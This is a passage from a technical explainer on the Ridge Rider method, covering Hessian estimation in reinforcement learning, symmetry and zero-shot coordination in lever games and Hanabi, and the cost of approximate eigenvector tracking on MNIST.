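Everything so far assumes complete knowledge of the tree, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has only trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards from its own attempts. The standard way to estimate a gradient from these is to weight the gradient of each trajectory's log-probability by its reward and average the results. Software usually computes this estimate by differentiating a surrogate, the log-probability times the reward.

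Differentiating the surrogate a second time doesn't give the Hessian. In the three-decision tree, each logit affects only its own decision's log-probability, so the off-diagonal entries of the result are all zero. At the uniform policy, its average has diagonal entries −1.125, −0.5625 and −0.5625. This matrix has no positive eigenvalue, so the ridge doesn't appear in it.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, fix this with an operator they call MagicBox:

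□ = exp(τ − stop(τ))

Here τ is the summed log-probability of the actions that led to a reward, and stop(τ) has the same value but is treated as a constant in differentiation. The operator always equals 1, so multiplying a reward by it leaves the reward's value unchanged. Its first derivative is ∇τ, which gives the usual gradient estimate. Its second derivative is ∇²τ + (∇τ)(∇τ)ᵀ, and the extra product links decisions on the same path. In the small tree, averaging over trajectories now gives the exact Hessian, including the 0.6875s.

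The estimate is correct on average, but an estimate from a single batch of trajectories can be far off. Foerster and colleagues tested it on a repeated two-player game whose derivatives they could calculate. With 100,000 samples, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the Hessian.

*Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) reduces the noise by replacing raw rewards with advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and it normally comes from a learned value function. If the value function is exact, the estimate remains correct on average.

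Parker-Holder and colleagues used Loaded DiCE to run Ridge Rider on ten trees per depth, with 100 samples per estimate and the same budget as before. The method alternated between taking a step along the ridge and updating the value function. At depths 4 and 6 it clearly outperformed an actor-critic baseline, which trains a policy and a value function together by gradient descent. It also found more rewarded leaves than the baseline on the larger trees. Parker-Holder and colleagues call these results only indicative because the problem is so simple.

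One likely difficulty with larger trees is that the policy rarely reaches any particular deep decision. In a full binary tree, a uniform policy reaches a given decision nine levels below the top once in 512 attempts on average. A batch of 100 attempts will usually miss it, and that decision's row of the estimated Hessian is then all zeros.

### Cheaper estimates can lose the ridge

Loaded DiCE has a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that reduces noise further by discounting the influence of earlier actions. In the second derivative, the estimator multiplies the term linking two decisions k steps apart by λ^k. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the curvature of the small tree's ridge but keeps its direction. With λ = 0, the estimated Hessian at the uniform policy is zero. LVC, an older low-variance estimator, drops the same terms and also gives zero.

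Farquhar and colleagues cite the argument that these terms can be discounted because they are noisy and become small near a local optimum. That is reasonable for an ordinary learner already close to a solution, but Ridge Rider starts from a uniform policy, where these terms are the whole Hessian in the small tree. Discounting them would lose less in a network that shares parameters between decisions.

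Later studies of meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to learn new tasks quickly, confirm that noise is a problem. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports large variance in the Hessian estimates from both DiCE and Loaded DiCE, and recommends LVC, which has lower variance but a small bias. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) also finds high variance, and argues that the naive second derivative is better for meta-learning. The variance finding applies to Ridge Rider too, but the argument about bias doesn't, because Ridge Rider needs the Hessian of the expected reward itself.

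### Why noise is worse when the eigengap is small

Noise matters more for eigenvectors than for eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the damage in terms of the true matrix's eigengap. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) restates the bound, which for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is

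sin(angle of error) ≤ 2 × (size of the matrix error) / eigengap

In the small tree, estimating the matrix from 100 trajectories with raw rewards gives a typical matrix error of 0.15. The eigengap is 0.97, so the bound allows the eigenvector to be off by about 18 degrees, though the typical angle is nearer 5 degrees. If the gap were 0.1, the right-hand side would be 3, which rules out nothing, and the same noise could mix the eigenvector thoroughly with its neighbour. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

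The step-halving rule makes this harder to handle. Halving the step works if the eigenvector really turned along the way, but if the old and new estimates differ because they came from different trajectories, a shorter step won't bring them closer together, and the ride ends unnecessarily.

### Curvature in deep reinforcement learning since 2025

Recent researchers have mostly used curvature to steady a single training run, and several leave out the parts of the Hessian required for branching. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) estimates only the diagonal and uses it to scale each parameter's step. The eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are the coordinate axes, and in the three-decision tree the true diagonal is zero, so this method would find no negative-curvature direction to follow.

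*Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition* (2026) explains why the full Hessian is unpopular. It has both positive and negative eigenvalues, which can destabilise a second-order optimizer, and one of its terms is especially noisy. That term measures how a change in the policy alters the value of actions by changing the agent's later behaviour. Ridge Rider needs eigenvalues of both signs, and the noisy term reveals the two leaves in the small tree, because turning left at the top is worth more if the agent will also turn left at decision 2.

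For language models, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) computes the curvature along a given direction using a model of only the last layer. This avoids forming the whole Hessian, and the compute per sample grows with the number of possible tokens times the number of features. A copy could use this method to check with little compute whether its ridge still has negative curvature, but it would need to have the ridge already.

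*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured eigenvalues in the final layer of language models trained on human preferences, a task related to reinforcement learning. With DPO, a common training method, the largest eigenvalue was about 150 and the most negative about −143. Negative curvature seems plentiful even after training, but these figures are averages over batches. Noise makes the lowest eigenvalue of a batch lower on average than that of the full data, so some of the −143 may be sampling error. For the same reason, a Ridge Rider that picked its ridges from small batches might branch along directions that are only noise.

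Curvature can also change scale during training. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that add random noise of width σ to a continuous action, such as the force on a joint. Under certain conditions, the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows in expectation like 1/σ² as the noise shrinks. In the trees, all the second derivatives instead shrink to zero as the policy concentrates on one leaf. A step length or stopping threshold tuned on trees may therefore be badly wrong for a robot.

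## A lever game: symmetry and repeated eigenvalues

Relabelled solutions only waste computation in a decision tree, but they can make separately trained players fail when they play together. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on a simple game where this happens. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6.

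The strangers know the rules and may agree on a training method beforehand, but they train separately and play together only once. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. The levers have no shared labels, so the players can't agree to pull "the third from the left". *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests language models on repeated lever games, prevents shared labels by giving each player its own random numbering of the levers.

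### Why self-play fails with a stranger

In self-play, a single run trains both players to increase their shared reward. In the lever game, this normally ends with both players pulling the same 1-lever, for a reward of 1. Each run is equally likely to end on any of the 1-levers, so players from different runs match with probability 1/7.

Cross-play measures this. If run A produces the policies A₁ and A₂ for the two seats in the game, and run B produces B₁ and B₂, their cross-play score is

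½ (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂))

where J is the expected reward. Runs that each pick a 1-lever average 0.14 in cross-play, and runs that each pick a 0.8 lever average 0.4. Runs that pick the 0.6 lever always get 0.6, because there is only one such lever. The best choice with a stranger is therefore the worst one in self-play, and a training run that sees only its self-play reward has no incentive to prefer it.

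Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced an easier version of the game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Over 30 runs, their self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

### Interchangeable parameters produce repeated eigenvalues

Ridge Rider's approach to this problem depends on a theorem about the Hessian. Suppose a loss has d parameters, including N separate sets of m parameters each, and exchanging any two sets leaves the loss unchanged. In the lever game, each 1-lever has a set of two parameters, one for each player, so N = 7 and m = 2. The parts of a network that handle different card colours can also form such sets, as can interchangeable hidden units. Under the theorem, the Hessian has at most d − m(N − 2) distinct eigenvalues at any point that all these exchanges leave unchanged.

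The proof, slightly rearranged from the one by Parker-Holder and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Let P be the matrix that exchanges two of the sets, so that L(Pθ) = L(θ). Differentiating twice gives PᵀH(Pθ)P = H(θ). At a point where Pθ = θ, this means that HP = PH. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then H(Pv) = PHv = λPv, so Pv is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ.
2. Vectors that no exchange alters have the same m entries in every set. The m shared entries and the d − mN entries outside the sets determine such a vector completely. These vectors therefore form a space of dimension d − m(N − 1), which can contribute at most that many distinct eigenvalues.
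3. The remaining directions form a space of dimension m(N − 1). For any eigenvector v in it, some exchange P changes v, so v − Pv is a nonzero eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Its only nonzero entries are in the two exchanged sets, where they are opposite. Moving one of these two blocks of entries to each of the other sets in turn gives N − 1 linearly independent eigenvectors, all with the same eigenvalue. Eigenvalues in this space therefore come in groups of at least N − 1, which leaves room for at most m distinct ones.

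Adding the two counts gives d − m(N − 1) + m = d − m(N − 2).

Step 3 is the useful part for coordination. With three or more interchangeable sets, an eigenvalue that occurs only once must have an eigenvector that no exchange alters. A copy that follows this eigenvector treats all the interchangeable options alike, so it never has to choose arbitrarily among them. With only two sets, the theorem gives a limit of d, which is no restriction. Exchanging the sets may then reverse the eigenvector, in which case a copy must choose arbitrarily which way to follow it.

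### The exact spectrum of the lever game

Give each player ten logits, which softmax turns into probabilities p for one player and q for the other. With r_a as the payoff of lever a, the expected reward is

J = Σ r_a p_a q_a

The slope of J along the first player's logit for lever a is p_a(r_a q_a − J). It is zero for every lever only if q_a = J/r_a, and the same argument for the other player gives p_a = J/r_a. Since probabilities sum to 1,

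J = 1/(7 + 2/0.8 + 1/0.6) ≈ 0.0896

At this point each player pulls each 1-lever with probability 0.090, each 0.8-lever with probability 0.112 and the 0.6-lever with probability 0.149. This is a mixed equilibrium. The low-paying levers need more probability because each player must make the other indifferent between all ten levers. Unlike the decision trees, this game therefore has a true saddle at finite logits, and no other policy pair with finite logits has zero gradient.

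Differentiating again shows that the Hessian entries linking two logits of the same player are all zero at the equilibrium. The block linking one player's logits to the other's is

J(diag(p) − ppᵀ)

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each positive eigenvalue of this block gives the full Hessian two eigenvalues. One is positive, with both players shifting towards the same levers, and the other is its negative, with the players shifting in opposite directions. Because J is a reward, the uphill directions are the ones that Ridge Rider follows. There are nine of them:

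| Rank | Uphill curvature | Where both players move | Reward in self-play | Average in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0127 | the 0.6 lever | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | one of the two 0.8 levers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | both 0.8 levers equally | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.0080, six times | one of the seven 1-levers | 1 | 0.14 |

The last three columns assume that a copy moves in a straight line in whichever of the two directions gives the higher self-play reward. The eigenvector of rank 0 has entries of 0.94 for the 0.6 lever, −0.18 for each 0.8 lever and −0.08 for each 1-lever. If both players' logits move five units along it, each player pulls the 0.6 lever with probability 0.97.

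The theorem allows at most 20 − 2 × 5 = 10 distinct eigenvalues here. There are actually nine: four positive, their four negatives, and zero. Zero occurs twice, once for each player, because adding a constant to all of a player's logits doesn't change that player's policy.

The six equal curvatures have no reproducible order. The choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary, as it is at an exact crossing of two eigenvalues, and the ones a program returns depend on rounding and on how it numbers the levers. "Rank 3" can therefore lead to different 1-levers in different runs. At rank 1, the direction is the same in every run except for its sign, which determines which of the two 0.8 levers the run reaches. Both signs give the same self-play reward, so two separate runs reach different levers half the time.

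### The ranking depends on the starting point

The 0.6 lever ranks first here because it has the lowest payoff and therefore the highest probability at the equilibrium. The steepest uphill direction thus leads to the best choice when playing with a stranger, and gradient ascent from a point extremely close to the equilibrium would reach that lever about half the time. But self-play usually starts near the uniform policy over all ten levers, where the gradient already points towards the 1-levers.

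At the uniform policy the ranking is reversed. The steepest uphill curvature, 0.0108, is repeated six times and belongs to the 1-levers. The next two, 0.0078 and 0.0068, involve the 0.8 levers, and the last, 0.0034, is for the direction towards the 0.6 lever. Players who started there and followed only the top six ridges, the limit used on the decision trees, would miss the 0.6 lever. Moving towards it would also lower the reward at first, which could end the ride immediately, as on the uneven decision tree.

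Parker-Holder and colleagues found their starting point numerically, by searching for a point with high entropy and a small gradient. Under their entropy objective for tabular problems, the equilibrium is a local minimum when the weight λ on the players' combined entropy is below about 0.12. A larger λ moves the starting point towards the uniform policy.

The published ranking matches the exact one only in first place. Ridge 0 leads to the 0.6 lever, ridges 2 and 6 lead to the 0.8 levers, and the other seven lead to 1-levers. In the exact calculation, the 0.8 levers are at ranks 1 and 2, and there are nine uphill directions rather than ten. A different starting point could explain some of this, since the order changes between the equilibrium and the uniform policy. But any start that is symmetric in the seven 1-levers gives six equal curvatures, which must occupy six consecutive ranks, and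 the published ranking never has more than three 1-lever ridges in a row. Either the numerical start was not quite symmetric, or some rides curved away from the levers they first headed towards.

### Fingerprints as a way to coordinate

Ridge Rider can coordinate without a list of symmetries because the ranks of unrepeated eigenvalues are the same in every run, provided the runs begin at the same symmetric start. Parker-Holder and colleagues turn this into a procedure that two strangers can agree on in advance:

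1. Each player runs Ridge Rider many times alone, following the same agreed list of fingerprints in every run.
2. For each fingerprint, a run keeps the policy with the highest self-play reward, which settles which way to follow the eigenvector.
3. The player pairs its own runs with each other and calculates the average cross-play score for each fingerprint.
4. In the real game, the player uses a policy with the highest-scoring fingerprint.

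The player uses its own runs in place of the stranger's. If a fingerprint leads to different levers in different runs, its cross-play score is low and the player rejects it. Nobody has to identify which levers are interchangeable.

The researchers averaged payoffs over 25 runs and repeated this five times. Ridge 0 had the highest average payoff, 0.6, so players using this procedure pull the 0.6 lever and coordinate perfectly.

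The score comparison is essential because a high rank only indicates steep curvature. If the odd lever gave a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.6, the steepest ridge would still lead to it in one direction, and the comparison would have to rule it out. The number of runs also matters, because the published pseudocode also pairs each run with itself. With 25 runs, this raises the expected score of a 1-lever ridge from 0.14 to about 0.18, which makes no difference here. With only two runs, each 1-lever ridge would score at least 0.5, and 1 if both runs picked the same lever.

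One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues had suggested random directions as an alternative that needs less computation. The same reviewer called the use of fingerprints a real strength and conceded that random directions would not offer this way of coordinating. Two strangers who each draw directions at random have no shared description, such as "the steepest ridge", that would let them both follow the same one.

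The procedure is likely to be fragile when the Hessian is noisy. The curvatures at ranks 1 and 2 differ by only 0.0006, so a small estimation error could swap them, and two players with the same fingerprint would then follow different ridges. Parker-Holder and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rewards and derivatives exactly. They cite the card game Hanabi as a motivation, but tested the procedure only on levers.

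### Other-Play, which needs to know the symmetries

Hu and colleagues change the training objective instead. Their method, Other-Play, maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], averaged over all known symmetries φ

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ(π₂) is the second policy after a random relabelling. In practice, each player sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. A player that favours a particular 1-lever then meets a partner that favours a random one, and they earn 1/7 on average. Relabelling doesn't change the 0.6 lever, so two players who choose it always earn 0.6, and Other-Play selects it. In the Other-Play paper's own game, the agents chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with agents from other runs.

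*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes a related solution to that game, in which each player considers only policies that respect the known symmetries. The best such policy also picks the 0.9 lever.

Other-Play has also worked in Hanabi, a much harder game than the lever game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. Permuting the five colours leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues gave their method these symmetries, which raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each card is playable, raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

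The required symmetries are easier to identify in Hanabi, where the colours are obvious, than in a new problem with no documented structure. Even a complete list of them may not be enough, because several incompatible policies can be equally good under Other-Play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that this happens in a two-stage lever game and proposes a tie-breaking rule.

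### Learning the symmetries from trained policies

Hu and colleagues left the discovery of symmetries to future work. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn them from trained policies. Each player trains several policies by self-play, searches for relabellings of actions and observations that turn these policies into others with about the same reward, and then uses these relabellings in Other-Play. The relabellings need not be exact symmetries of the rules, because two policies can earn the same total reward in different ways.

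The method recovered all six symmetries of a game with three equal levers and two rounds. The best policy is to pick a lever at random in the first round. If the players match, both repeat their choice, and otherwise both switch to the lever that neither has used. This earns a third of a point on average in the first round and a guaranteed point in the second. With two levers, this policy fails because there is no unused lever after a mismatch, and "repeat" and "switch" become incompatible policies that no relabelling connects. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

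In Hanabi, Other-Play reached a cross-play score of 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings and 8.61 when given all 120 colour permutations. Hu and colleagues reached 22.07 with the same colour permutations and a different base algorithm, so the lower score doesn't show that knowing the true symmetries is of little use. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, the learned relabellings raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered self-play from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores therefore narrowed mostly because self-play got worse.

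### Using more randomness instead

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) add a large bonus for randomness to an ordinary policy-gradient method instead of searching for symmetries. After training, they keep only each player's most probable action. They prove that with a large enough bonus, and separate parameters for every situation, training converges to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. The proof covers exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version also claimed convergence for finite steps with noisy gradients, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error.

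In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and barely changed the self-play score. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30.

| Method in two-player Hanabi | Told the symmetries? | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, Hu and colleagues | No | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task, Hu and colleagues | Yes | 24.06 | 22.07 |
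| Other-Play, Muglich and colleagues | Yes | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-Play with learned relabellings, Muglich and colleagues | No | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| Small randomness bonus, Forkel and colleagues | No | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Large randomness bonus, Forkel and colleagues | No | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The rows come from different base algorithms and networks, so small differences between papers mean little. But the large effect of a single training setting suggests that earlier comparisons may have used weak baselines.

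A large randomness bonus does not help in every game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned anything. Forkel and colleagues also give a counterexample that is in effect a small lever game, with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2. With a large bonus, the players give slightly more probability to the two levers worth 3. After training they choose between these two at random and average 1.5, although the unique lever would have given them 2. In the ten-lever game, the players would likewise end up choosing at random among the seven 1-levers and average 0.14 instead of 0.6.

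Ridge Rider also uses entropy to find its starting point, but then follows the ridges away from it. In the game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, the uphill curvatures at the mixed equilibrium are 0.315 and 0.245. The steeper direction leads to the lever that pays 2. The other leads to one of the two levers that pay 3, which gives an average cross-play score of 1.5. The fingerprint procedure would therefore choose correctly in a game where the randomness bonus fails. However, this calculation has only six parameters and uses an exact Hessian. The Hanabi agents are neural networks, for which even finding and ranking the steepest directions requires approximation.

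## Handwritten digits: the approximate algorithm and its cost

Exact Ridge Rider worked for the decision trees and the lever game but is impractical for almost any neural network. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore wrote an approximate version and tested it on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), a hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, one per digit. With biases, that makes 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 parameters. Although this is tiny by current standards, the Hessian has about 10 billion entries and fills 41 GB in single precision. Finding all its eigenvectors would take at least 10¹⁵ operations per step. The approximate algorithm uses the Hessian only through Hessian-vector products, because these need only vectors with one entry per parameter, at 0.4 MB each.

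### Finding a ridge to start on

The run starts from small random weights, near a saddle. At each branching point the algorithm draws a random rank r, up to some maximum, and looks for the eigenvector with the r-th most negative eigenvalue on one batch of images. It can choose the eigenvector's sign so that the first step goes downhill. When the ride ends, it draws another rank and continues from there.

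The archive therefore never holds more than one entry. This version doesn't search a tree. Finding a second solution requires running the algorithm again with different ranks.

The algorithm finds the eigenvector with the power method, the repeated multiplication that gradient descent resembles near a saddle. Without modification, the method finds the curvature of largest size, which is often positive. The usual remedy is to shift the matrix. For example, if the curvatures are 4, −0.9 and −1, subtracting 4 from each gives 0, −4.9 and −5. The eigenvectors stay the same, but the most negative curvature now has the largest size. Each multiplication shrinks the ratio of the −0.9 component to the −1 component by a factor of 0.98, so halving that ratio takes about 34 multiplications. For higher ranks, the standard approach is to remove the eigenvectors already found and start over, so finding the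 eigenvector of rank 30 requires finding the 29 before it.

Parker-Holder and colleagues mention the Lanczos method as an alternative. It makes each new product perpendicular to the earlier ones, and after m products it produces a small m × m matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. It usually needs fewer products than the power method, but recovering the eigenvectors requires storing all m vectors or recomputing them.

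*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) describes how rounding errors make Lanczos return extra copies of the same eigenvalue, called "ghosts". This matters for fingerprints because one ghost would push every later eigenvector down a rank. A symmetric start also has eigenvalues that really do repeat, and for each of these an error-free Lanczos run from one starting vector finds only one eigenvector. A single run is therefore a poor way to tell which repeats come from symmetry.

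### Correcting the eigenvector after each step

After moving from θ to θ′, the algorithm has an eigenvector e and eigenvalue λ that were right for the old Hessian. It first adjusts the eigenvalue:

λ ← λ + eᵀ(H(θ′) − H(θ))e

This is the first-order change in an eigenvalue when the matrix changes slightly. The algorithm then takes S gradient steps on e and λ together to reduce the residual

‖H(θ′)e/λ − e‖², with e scaled to length 1

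The residual is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ. This is true of any eigenvector paired with its own eigenvalue, so the formula does not distinguish the original ridge from the others. The copy stays on the original ridge only because the search starts from the old e and λ.

Splitting e into components cⱼ along the true eigenvectors shows which errors the correction removes. The residual becomes

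Σ cⱼ²(λⱼ/λ − 1)²

If the copy follows λ = −1 in the example above, a stray component has a weight of 25 along the direction with curvature 4, 1 along a flat direction, and only 0.01 along the neighbouring ridge at −0.9. So the correction quickly removes stray components along steep positive curvature but barely reduces those along a neighbouring ridge.

One advantage of the residual over the power method is that it can follow an eigenvector in the middle of the spectrum without first recomputing all the more negative ones.

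### What Theorem 2 says about the eigengap

Theorem 2 in the Ridge Rider paper gives a speed for this correction. After t gradient steps on e, the overlap with the correct eigenvector should be at least

1 − (1 − min(¼, Δ)/4)ᵗ

where Δ is the eigengap, and the step size for e is min(¼, Δ). The theorem also requires that the parameters have moved no further than min(¼, Δ)/β, where β again limits how fast the Hessian changes. With 236 steps, the number in the published digit experiment, the formula promises an overlap of 0.997 for an eigengap of 0.1. For an eigengap of 0.01 it promises only 0.45.

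The theorem is false as stated, and its formula is too optimistic, although a small eigengap does slow the correction. Near the correct eigenvector, a gradient step with step size η multiplies a small stray component by about 1 − 2η(λⱼ/λ − 1)². With curvatures of 4, −0.9 and −1, the eigengap is 0.1 and the theorem gives η = 0.1. Each step then multiplies the component along the curvature of 4 by −4, so even a rounding error in that direction soon spoils the estimate. The proof shows that the wanted eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue in the update, but it does not account for large negative eigenvalues, which also make components grow.

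The correction is stable in this example only if η is below 0.04. At that step size, halving the stray component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.9 takes about 870 steps. In general, the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the relative gap between eigenvalues, so if the neighbouring eigenvalue is ten times closer, the correction takes a hundred times as many steps.

The published settings suggest that the digit runs didn't separate eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues either. The step size for e was 0.00051. If the code used plain gradient descent, as the pseudocode does, and e stayed near length 1, then 236 steps removed about 21% of any component along a flat direction, but only 0.24% of a component whose eigenvalue was 10% away from the right one. Halving that component would take roughly 290 moves of the network's parameters. The copy was therefore probably following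 a blend of neighbouring eigenvectors for much of the run. That is a weaker result than following one ridge, though it may be good enough for training.

### How many products one step takes

Each of the 236 inner steps needs two Hessian-vector products, one to compute He and a second because the gradient of the residual contains H(He). Adjusting the eigenvalue adds two more, for a total of 474 products per move of the parameters. Building the Hessian column by column would take 101,770.

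A Hessian-vector product takes about as long as computing two gradients, so one move along the ridge takes as long as about 950 steps of gradient descent. With batches of 2,236 images, that is about as much computation as 35 passes of ordinary training over MNIST's 60,000 training images.

The figure of 236 came from a random search over settings, so it isn't a minimum. In another digit experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues used a single inner step, which reduces the total to four products per move. But the step size for e was much smaller, at 0.0000032. By the same calculation as before, 5,000 moves would remove only about 3% of a component along a flat direction. The copy would have adapted to very steep positive curvature and otherwise stayed close to its original direction.

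### What the digit experiments found

With 236 inner steps, approximate Ridge Rider trained a network to classify about 98% of both the training and the test images correctly without ever following the gradient. This doesn't show that the method is a good way to train networks, since gradient descent easily fits all the training images.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tried 2,000 random combinations of settings, with and without updating the eigenvector. Copies that kept their original direction never exceeded 90% accuracy, about what a linear classifier achieves. Random directions gave at most 30%, even when the researchers chose the sign that improved the fit.

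Random directions led to some leaf on the decision trees, but they fail on the digits. In a space of 101,770 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.003 with any particular eigenvector, so almost all of each step is orthogonal to that eigenvector.

The failure of fixed eigenvectors here is more informative because they were competitive on deep decision trees. A copy with a fixed direction moves in a straight line until it next branches. This works on a tree because pushing every logit further in the same direction makes the policy more likely to follow the same path. In the digit network, where the weights start near zero, moving in a straight line mostly enlarges one fixed pattern of weights, so it is a little surprising that this method reaches 90%.

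So the digit experiments support updating the eigenvector, at least for networks, but they don't show how accurate the update has to be. Parker-Holder and colleagues report classification accuracy but not the overlap between the estimated and true eigenvectors, and following a blend of several ridges might have trained the network just as well. Comparing the estimates with a few accurate eigenvectors computed along a ride would have helped settle this.

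### A different order of learning

In the experiment with one inner step per move, Parker-Holder and colleagues then kept the settings and initial weights the same and varied only the rank of the first eigenvector. They measured the accuracy for each digit, averaged over steps 200 to 600 and again over steps 4,000 to 5,000.

Copies on the steepest ridges learned 0 and 1 first, those on intermediate ridges learned 2 and 3 first, and those on ridges with ranks above 30 learned 8 first. This is probably because, when the weights are near zero, the curvature reflects how strongly pixels and labels correlate.

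This is good evidence that the choice of ridge affects training, because nothing else was deliberately varied. But two copies could learn 0 and 8 in opposite orders and still end up classifying every image identically. The runs also used different settings from the run that reached 98%, so we can't use that figure to judge how good these classifiers became.

Even if all the copies did reach 98% accuracy, any two could disagree on at most 4% of the ordinary test images, or 400 of the 10,000 in the MNIST test set, because each would be wrong on only 2%. A better test would count how often the copies disagree on images unlike the training data, such as rotated or partly covered digits. It should also include several gradient descent runs from different random weights, since these disagree to some extent as well. Without such a comparison, the digit experiment does not show that the copies' different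 routes led to different solutions.

### A cheaper estimate from the optimizer's Jacobian

Lorraine and colleagues found a way to use fewer products. They work with the Jacobian of the optimizer, the matrix that describes how a small change in the parameters carries over to the next step. For gradient descent with step size α it is

J = I − αH

where I is the identity matrix. J has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, and its eigenvalues are the factors 1 − αλ by which displacements grow or shrink near a saddle. The most negative curvature gives the largest eigenvalue of J, provided α is small enough, so the power method finds it directly and doesn't first need to know the largest positive curvature.

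With curvatures of 4, −0.9 and −1 and α = 0.4, the eigenvalues of J are −0.6, 1.36 and 1.4. Halving the component along −0.9 takes 24 products, compared with about 1,700 for the residual method at its largest stable step size. The two methods aren't interchangeable, because repeated multiplication by J always moves toward the direction of most negative curvature. To find other ridges, the program has to keep removing the eigenvectors with more negative curvature.

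On MNIST, Lorraine and colleagues compared how accurate the classifier became for a given number of products:

| Hessian-vector products | Jacobian estimate | Original Ridge Rider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 91% |

They attribute the saving to not having to keep re-estimating the most negative eigenvalue. The advantage is clear at 100,000 products and small at a million, and the comparison has no error ranges. The 11% in the first row is little better than guessing among ten digits.

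Accuracy is also an odd way to score an eigenvector estimate. A copy that drifted off its ridge onto a steeper one might well improve its accuracy faster, and it would then score better despite following the wrong eigenvector. Lorraine and colleagues stress that they didn't design the experiment to produce a strong classifier, and suggest that the method could eventually help train ensembles, groups of networks that vote on the answer. An ensemble would need copies that make different mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure whether they do.

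Lorraine (2023), in *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes the same comparison in a chapter based on this work.

### The reviewers' objection and the reply

One NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper objected to the time needed to find all the eigenvectors and to the number of copies, since a network could have as many ridges as parameters and each ridge needs its own copy. The reviewer asked for an analysis of both time and memory. Another reviewer doubted that the "tremendous expense" of finding the eigenvectors was justified in general.

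The researchers replied that the approximate algorithm uses Hessian-vector products to avoid computing the full Hessian. Each product takes time proportional to the number of parameters m, so a solution that takes N steps needs time proportional to m × N. Memory use depends on the search order, and for depth-first search it is proportional to m.

This answers the objection about time growing with the cube of m. It is less convincing as an estimate of the total time, because it leaves out the hundreds of products in each step. The number of products also depends on the eigengap, and larger networks may well have more eigenvalues close together. The digit experiment avoided the problem of the number of copies by following one ridge at a time.

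With a billion parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up 4 exabytes, which is too much to store, but a vector takes only 4 GB. A copy that stores its parameters and its eigenvector takes 8 GB. In the earlier example with six ridges per branching point, breadth-first search holds 1,728 copies after three branchings, which would need about 14 TB. Depth-first search never holds more than 34 copies, or 272 GB, which is manageable. However, it saves no time, because it still has to complete 1,884 rides to explore the same tree.

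### What curvature costs in large models

Hessian-vector products have become much more practical for large models since 2020. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, wrote that methods relying on them were still limited to a single GPU, and released software that spreads the work over several GPUs in one machine. Less than a year later, Granziol and Juarev computed products for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They compute the gradient at two nearby points and take the difference:

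Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

Each Hessian-vector product takes two ordinary gradient passes and a little extra arithmetic, and can be computed even when the model's parameters are split across many GPUs. The additional work for Lanczos was under 2% in the two timed examples.

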